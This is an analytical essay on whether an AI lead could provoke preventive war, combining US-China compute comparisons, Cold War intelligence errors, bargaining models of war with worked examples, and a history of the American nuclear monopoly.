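A country's share of computing power indicates what it can build next, whereas benchmarks measure the models it has already released. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* estimates that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent. It also counts 40 notable American models in 2024 and 15 Chinese ones. A five-to-one advantage in computing power is compatible with a lead of several months in models. If a country's computing power grew fivefold every year, a rival with a fifth as much would be one year behind. The comparison doesn't account for how efficiently each country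 uses its chips, and Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad.

Adoption, meaning how widely people and organisations use the technology, has the worst data of these measures. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track because nobody has to report downloading a free model and running it on their own machines. The committee names cost as one reason for the models' popularity. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones on both cost and performance. By the following spring, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

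When American firms use a Chinese model, China gains customers and perhaps some influence. But this does not show that China's own army or factories use AI well, which would matter more in a conflict.

### The first Soviet bomb

Before the United States had tested an atomic bomb, American officials were already guessing when the Soviet Union would have one. In 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant thought another country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty.

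Intelligence agencies' later estimates fell between the two. In 1946 the forerunner of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 the CIA considered mid-1950 the earliest date that was remotely possible and mid-1953 the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. By 20 September an American aircraft over the Pacific had collected radioactive dust from the test, but a CIA memorandum of that day repeated the estimate of mid-1953. President Truman announced the test three days later.

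So the United States had led by a little over four years, counting from its first test in July 1945. The analysts had underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could get and how much its scientists had learned from spies. Bush and Conant made a better estimate with less information, perhaps because they reasoned from what the physics allowed any competent country to do.

### The bomber and missile gaps

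In the 1950s American intelligence made the opposite error and overestimated Soviet strength. At an air show near Moscow in 1955, the Soviet air force flew ten of its new Bison bombers past the crowd. According to the usual account, the same ten then circled out of sight and came back with eight more, and foreign observers counted 28. By 1956 American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union would have as many as 800 heavy bombers by about 1960, but the Soviet Union ended up with fewer than 200. Alarmed by the supposed "bomber gap", Congress added about $900 million to the air force budget in 1956, more than President Eisenhower wanted.

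Photographs from U-2 spy planes, which began to fly over the Soviet Union that summer, showed far fewer bombers than the projections required. The next scare, about missiles, began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. The following year American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in his 1960 presidential campaign.

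By September 1961, American analysts had used photographs from the first spy satellites to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Historians now usually put the true number at four. The missile gap therefore favoured the United States, which by then had several dozen intercontinental missiles and about 80 missiles on submarines.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American analysts also tended to estimate what Soviet industry could produce, and readers mistook these estimates for forecasts. In the 1960s the analysts overcorrected. Albert Wohlstetter later showed that American forecasts had repeatedly been too low for Soviet missile numbers in those years. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

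### Acting on the perceived lead

All of these mistakes affected policy. Kennedy sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes in early 1961, months before the new estimate, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minutemen. The imaginary gap does not fully explain the build-up, since Kennedy continued it after learning the truth, and the armed services and Congress had their own reasons for wanting missiles. But Khrushchev's bluff gave them a good argument, and it left the Soviet Union facing a far larger American force than before. A government that fears it is behind will build weapons, while one that believes it has until 1953 may see no hurry to seek an agreement, prepare a defence or attack.

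Opinion on AI can change as quickly. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cites an estimate by David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, that the United States was six to nine months ahead in June. A month later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how Kimi K3 had shaken Silicon Valley, after American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. The impression that China had caught up came from a public ranking. The cyber tests that showed Kimi K3 far behind came out six days after the headline, in a technical report that fewer people will have read.

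Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks that fear now shapes American views of the lead more than any benchmark does. She describes people in Washington worrying about one Chinese advantage after another. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and in her view power cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips. They also worry about talent, but of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian may be too quick to dismiss electricity, because chips are easier to buy or smuggle than a power grid is to build. But she is right that people often mistake an advantage in one input for an advantage in the result.

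She also asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded from their policies that they simply wanted the largest lead possible. Better measurement cannot reassure a government that has never decided how large a lead would be enough. America's rivals have to judge the same lead with less access to its laboratories and more reason to assume the worst.

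## Why an expected shift in power can lead to war

Two governments could measure a technological lead correctly, agree on what it meant, and still go to war over it. Political scientists usually explain such wars by a commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, so a declining rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. The declining state can be the leader, if others are about to catch up, or a state behind it, if the leader is about to pull away.

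### Why war is a puzzle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that fighting harms both sides. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. War would leave each with 30 on average, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 30. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares this with the old puzzle of why strikes happen when they cost both workers and employers money.

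Anarchy explains why a state is able to attack, but not why it would fight when a less destructive bargain is available. Fearon finds the same gap in the usual account of preventive war. A rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it should be willing to offer the declining state concessions to avoid one.

Poor information is one reason bargaining can fail. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, the tsar and his advisers refused to make real concessions because they believed Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese government knew much more about the quality of its army than the Russians did, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe its claims, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

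The commitment problem can cause a war even when neither side has anything to hide.

### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, such as territory, trade or influence. They value next year's prize at 0.9 today, the following year's at 0.81, and so on, so the whole series is worth 10. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize this year and every year after.

One of the states is in decline. It would win a war today with probability 0.6, and a war next year or later with probability *q*. War costs it *c*. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − *c*, or 6 − *c*.

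If it waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year the declining state can count only on what it could get by fighting then, which is 10*q* − *c*. If that figure is negative, it would rather give in than fight, and it gets nothing. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × max(0, 10*q* − *c*)

| Chance of winning next year (*q*) | Cost of war (*c*) | Fighting now | Waiting, at most | Choice |
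|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 1.9 | Fight |
| 0.55 | 1 | 5 | 5.05 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | Wait |

When *q* is 0.2 and *c* is 1, the declining state fights, although war leaves both states worse off. Suppose the war costs the rising state 1 as well. It has a 40 per cent chance of winning today, so it can expect 3 from the war, while the declining state can expect 5. If they permanently divided the prize 60–40 in the declining state's favour, the rising state would get 4 and the declining state 6, each 1 more than from war. But a year later the rising state would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war. It could then demand nine-tenths of the prize every year, and the declining state would accept, because a war would get it no more than that. The declining state can foresee this. The rising state would gladly promise to keep to the 60–40 division, but nobody could enforce the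 promise.

When *q* is 0.55, the declining state loses so little strength that this year's whole prize makes up for the loss. With a cost of 1, it would fight if it expected its chance of winning to fall below about 0.54, a drop of only six percentage points.

A higher cost of war, *c*, makes fighting now less attractive, but it also weakens the threat to fight later, which is the declining state's only leverage. These effects nearly cancel out while *c* is small. Once *c* passes 2, a later war is worth nothing to the declining state, so any further cost only makes fighting now less attractive. Above 5, the declining state prefers to wait. At 6, it keeps the peace but gets only one good year, followed by whatever the rising state chooses to leave it.

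A nuclear war would do more harm than almost any gain could justify, which is a strong reason to doubt that states with secure nuclear arsenals will go to war over a technological lead. But a state deterred from war still expects to lose a great deal by waiting, so it has good reason to look for less damaging ways to stop its rival.

Fearon's general condition, for cases where a later war would still be worth something to the declining state, is that it attacks when

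δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and δ is the discount factor, which is 0.9 in the example. With *q* at 0.2 and *c* at 1, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.01. With *q* at 0.55, the left side falls to 0.005 and the condition fails.

### Fear of a later peace

RAND treats the certainty of an enemy attack as one of the two main considerations for a government thinking of striking first. In Fearon's model, by contrast, the declining state attacks even if it is sure that nobody will ever attack it, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger. His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to gain great leverage over American policy. Fearon thinks the United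 States went to war in 1991 to prevent that.

Fearon also uses the model to explain part of what happened in 1914. German leaders expected Russia to grow much stronger within a few years. A stronger Russia might never have attacked, but it could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which German and Austrian leaders thought might break up Austria-Hungary. Russia had good reason to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making, because a stronger Russia could have pushed harder and Austria would have had to accept it.

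The states in Fearon's model understand each other's aims perfectly, so a rising state gains nothing by proving that it is peaceful. But it can have an incentive to limit its new strength, or hand some of it over, to avoid an attack. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A power that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too. Real governments worry about each other's aims, so signals of restraint that an aggressive state would be reluctant to send may still help.

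### How fast the balance changes

In the worked example, the rising state takes all the benefits of peace from next year onwards. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks instead what is the most it could credibly promise. It can promise to keep for itself only what it could get by fighting, and give the rest away. Nobody would believe a promise to keep less than that. If B is the value of the whole series of prizes, and M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining states could get from a war, the two states cannot avoid war when

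δM₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left side measures how much the rising state gains from the shift in power. The right side is the surplus that the two states save by not fighting. In the example, if war costs each state 1, the surplus is 10 − (3 + 5), or 2. When *q* is 0.2, the rising state's war payoff increases from 3 to 7. The left side is then 0.9 × 7 − 3, or 3.3, which is more than the surplus, so the states fight. When *q* is 0.55, the left side is 0.15, which is less than the surplus.

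On Powell's assumption, the declining state fights only if its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.6 to below about 0.34, a drop of 26 percentage points instead of six. The numbers apply only to this example, but the large gap between them is a reason to be suspicious of any claim about how large a shift must be to cause a war, because the answer depends heavily on how the two states would share the gains from peace.

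The speed of the shift also matters. In Powell's version, a fall from 0.6 to 0.2 in a single year leads to war, but if the same fall is spread over four equal annual steps, the rising state can give up enough each year to keep the peace. A "year" here is the time between one bargain and the next. A technology that changes the military balance faster than governments can renegotiate is therefore more dangerous than slow economic growth that eventually has the same effect.

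Powell also finds shifting power behind other kinds of war. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which in effect shifts power to the opponent. If the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful agreement exists that both will keep. Fearon doubts that the advantage has ever been quite that large. European leaders had extreme ideas about the value of moving first in 1914, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

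A concession can shift power too. In 1939 Stalin wanted Finland to give up tiny islands that he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon later showed that states can avoid this kind of war if each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly. The danger is a concession that changes the odds suddenly, such as the surrender of a mountain pass.

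Some wars can start without a shift in power. Powell notes that maintaining enough forces to deter an opponent indefinitely may cost more than a war that removes the threat. A state in an expensive arms race could therefore decide to fight even if neither side was gaining an advantage.

### When the rising state can choose to stop

A country's economy may grow whether or not its neighbours approve, but a government chooses whether to start a weapons programme. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) show that this choice can prevent the war that an expected shift in power would otherwise cause. In their model, peace always prevails if a rival can see the programme perfectly. Starting a programme large enough to transform the balance of power would provoke an attack, so the state does not start one.

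In the worked example, a programme that would cut the declining state's chance of winning to 0.2 provokes a war worth 3 to the rising state. If the rising state did not start the programme, it would get 4 under the 60–40 division and save the programme's cost.

A state that can hide its programme may be tempted to finish it in secret, before its rival can stop it. The rival must decide whether to attack on suspicion. Suppose peace is worth 6 to the rival if there is no programme. If the rival fails to notice a hidden one, it gets only 1.5, which is its usual 0.6 this year plus 0.9 for all later years. Attacking is worth 5, so the rival attacks when it believes the chance of a hidden programme is more than about 22 per cent. At that level of suspicion, about 78 per cent of the countries it attacked would have no programme.

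Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. If the attacker lost 0.5 instead of 1 by going to war, it would attack even if it saw only about a 12 per cent chance that the other country was arming. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 resembles a preventive war against a country that is not arming. American officials cited Iraq's suspected nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a main reason for the war, but inspectors later found no active nuclear programme and no stockpiles.

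Their argument implies that inspection and good intelligence can prevent wars, but only if the state watching is willing to attack. At a cost of 6, the declining state in the example would watch the whole programme and do nothing. Better information can reassure a government that its rival has no secret programme, but it can also make war more likely by showing that the rival's demands have no limit, which removes the government's main reason to wait. Powell describes how the British government became increasingly sure in 1939 that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy Hitler, and then decided to fight.

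### Uncertain progress

A government may know that a programme exists without knowing how close it is to success. In a 2016 model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, one state can invest in nuclear weapons while another observes its effort and progress imperfectly.

The worked example shows why the timing matters. Suppose the programme has a probability *s* of succeeding by next year. If it succeeds, the declining state's position is worth 1, as before. If it fails, the declining state can still attack next year and get 5. Waiting is then worth up to

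1 + 0.9 × [*s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 5] = 5.5 − 3.6*s*

Fighting now is worth 5, so the declining state attacks only if *s* is above about 14 per cent. It has good reason to delay the decision while the programme's success seems distant, but that reason disappears as the programme advances. If it underestimates the programme, as American intelligence underestimated the Soviet one, it can miss its chance to attack.

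Bas and Coe's earlier article, *Arms Diffusion and War*, deals with weapons that are beginning to spread. They find that when one side already has the weapon, war is more likely if the shift in power would be large, likely and lasting. When neither side has it, war is more likely if one is better placed to get it and both fear that war would follow anyway if that side succeeded. This second case is closer to a race for a technology that does not exist yet.

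### What makes governments consider preventive war

In these models, the declining state needs only a few numbers to decide. Levy's *Preventive War*, which discusses what affects such decisions in practice, treats prevention as a motive for war. Levy cannot think of any war that this motive was enough to cause by itself. Fearon acknowledges that even in 1914, German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Their fear of Russian growth may therefore only have made them more willing to risk war.

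Levy expects the motive for preventive war to be stronger when the shift is large and the declining state thinks it will be permanent. British leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's gains to be temporary, which Levy considers the critical reason for appeasement. The speed of the shift may also matter, because leaders treat it as a clue to how far the shift will go and because a fast shift leaves them less time to find allies or rearm. Even a limited shift can provoke an attack if it would take the rival across an important military threshold, above all the possession of nuclear weapons.

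A state's expectations about its rival also matter. Israel's leaders took the sale of Czech weapons to Egypt in 1955 very seriously because they already believed another war was inevitable and had failed to get enough arms from France or the United States. Britain, by contrast, let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without going to war. In Levy's view, a declining state is less tempted to attack if it can protect itself by other means, such as alliances, rearmament or economic recovery.

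A government also has to consider what a war would achieve. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". Levy notes that a limited strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. In the worked example, suppose victory secured the prize for only three years, and the balance then shifted as it would have without a war. Fighting would be worth about 1.4 and waiting up to 1.9, so the declining state would wait. The target's ability to rebuild is a serious problem for anyone who wants to stop a technology by force, because bombs can destroy a laboratory more easily than its scientists' knowledge.

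Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a related objection to the whole theory. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that an explanation of war should also explain peace, and Leventoğlu and Slantchev think no existing version of the commitment problem does. If two states fight because neither can trust the other's promises, it is unclear how they could later make peace. The worked example avoids this problem by assuming that one side wins everything permanently, but few wars end that way.

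Domestic politics can restrain or encourage a government. Scott Silverstone, whose work Levy discusses, argues that Britain and France held back when Germany remilitarised the Rhineland in 1936 partly because they feared that even a successful war would divide their own people and leave Europe with an order that few regarded as legitimate. Elected leaders may also care less about distant dangers, because they face the political consequences of a war now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. In the model, the discount factor represents how much leaders value the future. If they value next year's prize at half of this year's, the whole series is worth 2. With *q* still at 0.2 and a cost of 0.2, again a tenth of the total, fighting is worth 1 and waiting up to 1.1, so they wait.

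But Levy also cites psychological evidence that people take greater risks when they expect to lose something. He gives Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an example. Japan was the weaker country, which should have discouraged an attack, but its leaders expected their position to get steadily worse.

Burdette and Demelash draw on this literature in their framework for judging the risk of preventive war over AGI.

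### Do declining powers start the major wars?

Dale Copeland makes a much stronger claim for the preventive motive in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), arguing that major wars typically begin when a dominant military power fears a steep decline. He expects such a decline to be more dangerous in a bipolar system, with two leading states, than in a multipolar one, with several. Levy explains that a declining state in a multipolar system can more easily find allies to protect it later, and that a costly war would expose it to powers that had stayed out. In a bipolar system, no third state is close enough in strength to profit much if the war exhausts the declining state.

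For Japan in 1941, Copeland points to trade restrictions that began in the Depression and threatened to cut the country off from essential resources. He argues that Japanese leaders came to see a desperate war as the lesser evil.

*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) treats both Japan and Germany in the Second World War as weak but rising states that went to war. This conflicts with Fearon's and Powell's models, which imply that a rising state should keep the peace and wait until it is stronger. Monteiro and Debs conclude that a theory of war has to explain why economies grow or stop growing, which the earlier models treat as given.

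Their disagreement with Copeland is partly about which dates and measures of power to use. Japan had been growing for decades, but by 1941 an oil embargo threatened to stop its navy. Germany's army had grown enormously since 1933, but its leaders believed that the Soviet Union and the United States would outgrow Germany in the long run. If historians can call the same state rising or declining, depending on the measure and how many years ahead they look, Copeland's claim is difficult to disprove. Testing it requires evidence of what leaders expected before the war, not only what they said afterwards to justify it.

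The historian A. J. P. Taylor went further than Copeland, claiming that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest" (quoted by Fearon). Levy's judgement that the preventive motive has never been sufficient by itself is easier to defend, but few wars have a single sufficient cause, so the motive could still have mattered a great deal.

### Twelve wars in sixteen transitions

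Graham Allison made a broader version of the argument famous in *Destined for War* (2017). He named it "Thucydides's Trap" after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Allison counted 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war.

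Allison's figure of 75 per cent depends on which cases he included. There is no complete official list of power transitions, and historians tend to remember the ones that led to war. If he overlooked eight peaceful cases, the rate would be 12 in 24, or half. Even if his 16 cases were a random sample, a sample that small would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from just under half to over 90 per cent.

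His count also includes both wars that rising powers started to conquer their neighbours and wars that declining powers started to prevent their own decline, so the total cannot show how often fear of decline leads to war. He counts the First World War as a contest between a rising Germany and a ruling Britain, but the German leaders who took the greatest risks in 1914 were worried about Russia, which they expected to overtake Germany.

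The figure also lacks a clear baseline. Many of the cases come from centuries when Europe's great powers often fought each other, whether or not one was overtaking another. Without knowing how often powers went to war when their relative strength was stable, nobody can say how much a transition adds to the danger. Neither of the two cases that Allison dates after 1945, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union and the rise of reunified Germany within Europe, led to war between the states concerned. We would expect this from the worked example when war becomes extremely destructive, but two cases aren't enough to establish it.

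### Statistical tests

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing many pairs of states, including those that stayed at peace. In a 2003 study, Douglas Lemke tested the preventive motive on pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992. *Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* extended his analysis by adding the interest rates that governments paid on their debts.

*Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022) presents evidence that war is more likely when governments have to pay more to borrow. A plausible explanation is that expensive credit, though it makes war harder to fund, also makes peace harder to buy. In the worked example, the rising state can offer no more than this year's prize, although its future share is worth 8.1. If it could borrow against that share, it could pay the declining state enough to prevent the war. The article's theoretical model also implies that unlikely but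 extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous, but its historical test concerns interest rates, so it does not confirm this.

The theory is about what leaders expect, but most data record only what happened. If a state attacks to prevent its decline and succeeds, the decline never appears in the data. Bell and Johnson try to solve this problem in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They build a statistical model that predicts states' future power and use its predictions as a stand-in for leaders' expectations. They find that when one state's expected chance of winning a future war against another rises, the other becomes more likely to start a war against it.

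Their result supports the theory better than Allison's count does, because it distinguishes the state that is rising from the state that attacks. But a statistical forecast can differ greatly from what a government believed. If the United States had attacked out of fear of the imaginary missile gap, an accurate forecast would have made the war look unprovoked. The finding also concerns only the direction of the effect. A state can become much more likely to attack and still be very unlikely to do so.

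If Debs and Monteiro are right, the data are also incomplete because states that expect an attack will abandon their most threatening programmes or never start them. The shifts most likely to cause a war are therefore the least likely to occur. A researcher who looked only at completed shifts could conclude that other states tolerate rising powers, even though the threat of force had prevented the most dangerous shifts.

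Levy criticises studies such as Lemke's for relying on a single index of national power, and recommends measuring military, economic and demographic strength separately. Even separate measures would track gradual growth better than a sudden technological breakthrough such as the first Soviet bomb.

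## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

After 1945 the United States faced the situation that models of preventive war describe. It had a weapon that its main rival lacked, it expected the rival to build one within a few years, and until then it could attack without fear of nuclear retaliation. It did not attack, and the Soviet Union did not submit. One reason may be that the American position was much weaker than most people knew.

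### The bombs and the bombers

The American government kept the size of its arsenal secret even from most of its members. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the country's atomic energy law, asked whether the United States had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said only the atomic energy commissioners, some senior officers and a few others knew.

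The Department of Energy published official figures in 1993. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher ones.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

Each of Gartner's figures is almost exactly halfway between two consecutive official ones. For example, 110 is midway between 50 and 170. Most likely, the official figures are mid-year counts, and Gartner's series averages them to estimate year-end totals. If so, the two series are consistent. The United States had about 50 bombs when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948, and about 190 when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

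For most of the monopoly, the American arsenal posed very little threat. In April 1947 the United States probably had the parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true state of the stockpile that year, according to *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002). The armed forces estimated that they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, a number they did not have until 1951.

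The bombs were also hard to keep ready. Each contained an initiator, a small device that used the radioactive element polonium to start the chain reaction at the right moment. Half of the polonium decays every 138 days, so after a year an initiator would have only about a sixth of it left. The polonium came from the Hanford reactor in Washington state, which technical problems threatened to close. Assembling one bomb took a team of about forty specialists around two days, and there were too few teams even for the few bombs that existed.

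Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry these weapons, one at a time. The history website Weapons and Warfare puts their number at 60 in late 1948. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs, so the crews, based in New Mexico, would have had to get ready, collect and load the bombs, and fly to a forward base overseas. The site estimates that this would have taken five or six days. The rest of Strategic Air Command, the air force's long-range bomber force, was also in poor condition. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Air Command* reports that few of its bomber and fighter groups were fully manned or operational at the end of 1947. In January 1949 its new commander, Curtis LeMay, ordered a practice attack on an airfield near Dayton, Ohio. By his account, not one crew completed the mission as planned.

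Moody's *Building a Strategic Air Force* (1995), the official air force history, dates the decision to build a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947, more than two years after Hiroshima, and adds that tight budgets then slowed the work. The delay suggests that the United States did not intend to exploit its monopoly.

### What an atomic attack would have achieved

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what the planned attack would do to the Soviet Union. They gave the question to six officers from the army, navy and air force, led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon. The war plan at the time, Trojan, began with atomic attacks on 70 urban areas over about 30 days.

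In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) concluded that these attacks would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently. The attacks could kill up to 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties. Even 2.7 million deaths would be only about a tenth of the Soviet death toll in the Second World War, which the Soviet government had survived and won.

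The officers did not expect the attacks alone to make the Soviet Union surrender. They thought the bombing would convince most Soviet people that their government's propaganda was true and make them more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. It would weaken later, mainly because the attacks would destroy much of the country's oil refining and leave its tanks and aircraft short of fuel.

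These estimates were optimistic, because the committee had to assume, under its instructions, that every bomb would reach its target. The Joint Chiefs left it to another study to estimate how many bombers would get through. They also described the psychological conclusions as only informed opinions. But Harmon was an air force general with little reason to play down what bombing could do, and his committee still wanted the bomb used early in any war, calling it the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to the Soviet war effort.

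American planners accepted that bombing would not stop the Soviet offensives. David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes Offtackle, the emergency war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949. Under its assumptions, the Western allies would lose most of continental Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and then fight their way back as they had in 1944 and 1945. The United States had a monopoly on the weapon, but its military did not think this gave it a decisive advantage. It could have hurt the Soviet Union badly, but its allies would have been occupied and it would have had to fight another long war.

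### The Soviet response

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, to build a Soviet bomb. According to Holloway, Stalin saw the use of the bomb against Japan as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deprive it of gains in the Far East and give the United States the upper hand in the peace settlement. A small wartime research effort became a crash programme in a country devastated by the war. By 1950 the CIA estimated that the programme employed at least 330,000 people.

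Espionage helped the Soviet Union build its bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium design, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it. Historians often estimate that spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The spies could not supply uranium, which the Soviet Union at first had very little of. Soviet scientists found some in occupied Germany, and much more came from mines in Eastern Europe. Even so, the first test came twenty months after the deadline the government had set in 1946.

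Meanwhile the Soviet Union relied on its army. It reorganised its ground and air forces for large offensives and strengthened its air defences against American bombers. The fragmentary evidence that Holloway has seen suggests that Soviet planners in 1950 imagined much the same war as the Americans did, in which American bombing would fail to defeat the Soviet Union and the Soviet army would drive the Western powers out of Europe and the Middle East. Although the Soviet Union could not bomb American cities, it could offset the American lead by threatening to occupy Western Europe.

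Soviet leaders played down the bomb in public. Stalin told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. In November 1947 Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, declared that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to exist, although the Soviet Union did not test one until almost two years later. The scale of the Soviet crash programme is better evidence of what Stalin thought than either statement.

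Stalin also feared that any concession would invite more demands. Holloway describes a policy he called "tenacity and steadfastness". American officials had hoped the bomb would make Stalin more flexible at the London foreign ministers' meeting in September 1945, but he took a harder line on the peace settlement because he did not want to look weak. Holloway concludes that the bomb made Soviet leaders more cautious about war and less willing to compromise.

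Soviet troops left northern Iran in the spring of 1946, after staying past an agreed deadline. Some people see this as a sign that the Soviet Union yielded to the American nuclear monopoly, but the withdrawal can be explained without it. The United States and Britain had protested publicly, and Iran had offered the Soviet Union an oil concession in return for leaving. Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

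The Soviet Union did not announce its first test. When Truman announced it in September 1949, the Soviet news agency suggested that the Americans had detected blasting for construction work, and added that the Soviet Union had possessed the bomb since 1947. Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), a history of the end of the monopoly, describes how much each government had to guess about the other in these years. Secrecy was useful to the Soviet Union because it had almost no bombs to use for several months after the test. Holloway reports that it did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November, or for a third until the end of December.

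### Berlin and the limits of nuclear pressure

The Berlin blockade was the clearest test of Soviet conduct under the monopoly. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin, and the United States and Britain supplied the city by air. In July Truman sent B-29s to Europe, which Holloway calls the most overt use of the bomb to support foreign policy in those years. The aircraft had not been modified to carry atomic bombs, but their arrival implied that the United States might defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons.

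If the monopoly had thoroughly intimidated Stalin, he probably would not have begun the Berlin blockade, and he would have had reason to end it when the bombers arrived. Instead, he continued it for another ten months. He pressed the United States hard but left it to decide whether to start a war. His forces did not seize the city, although its Western garrisons were tiny, and they did not shoot down the transport aircraft.

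The Berlin blockade ended on 12 May 1949, probably for reasons that had little to do with the bomb. According to Weapons and Warfare, Stalin had realised by January that he could not starve the city into submission, and Western sanctions had cut imports into the Soviet zone of Germany by almost half. It is harder to judge whether the bomb deterred him from using force. Soldiers on both sides knew that a fight over Berlin could become a general war, which Stalin would have had good reason to avoid even if the Americans had had no atomic weapons.

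Stalin's behaviour after the American monopoly ended suggests that fear of it had not been the main thing holding him back. In September 1949, almost four weeks after the Soviet test, his government told the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung not to attack the South. By the end of January 1950 Stalin had changed his mind. Holloway attributes this more to the communist victory in China than to the Soviet bomb, since the Soviet arsenal was still far too small to have changed the balance much.

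Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) finds that nuclear states were no more successful than other states when they made threats demanding some change from an opponent. In their earlier study of 210 such threats, about a fifth of those from nuclear states succeeded, against about a third of those from states without nuclear weapons. They think nuclear threats work mainly in defence. A state that wants territory gains little by threatening to devastate it, and the opponent has reason to doubt the threat because using nuclear weapons would do the state heavy political damage.

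These results do not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, because nuclear states may make harder demands or confront more determined opponents. The data also leave out any state that gave way before anyone threatened it. Such influence could matter a great deal under a monopoly, when everyone already knows who has the bomb.

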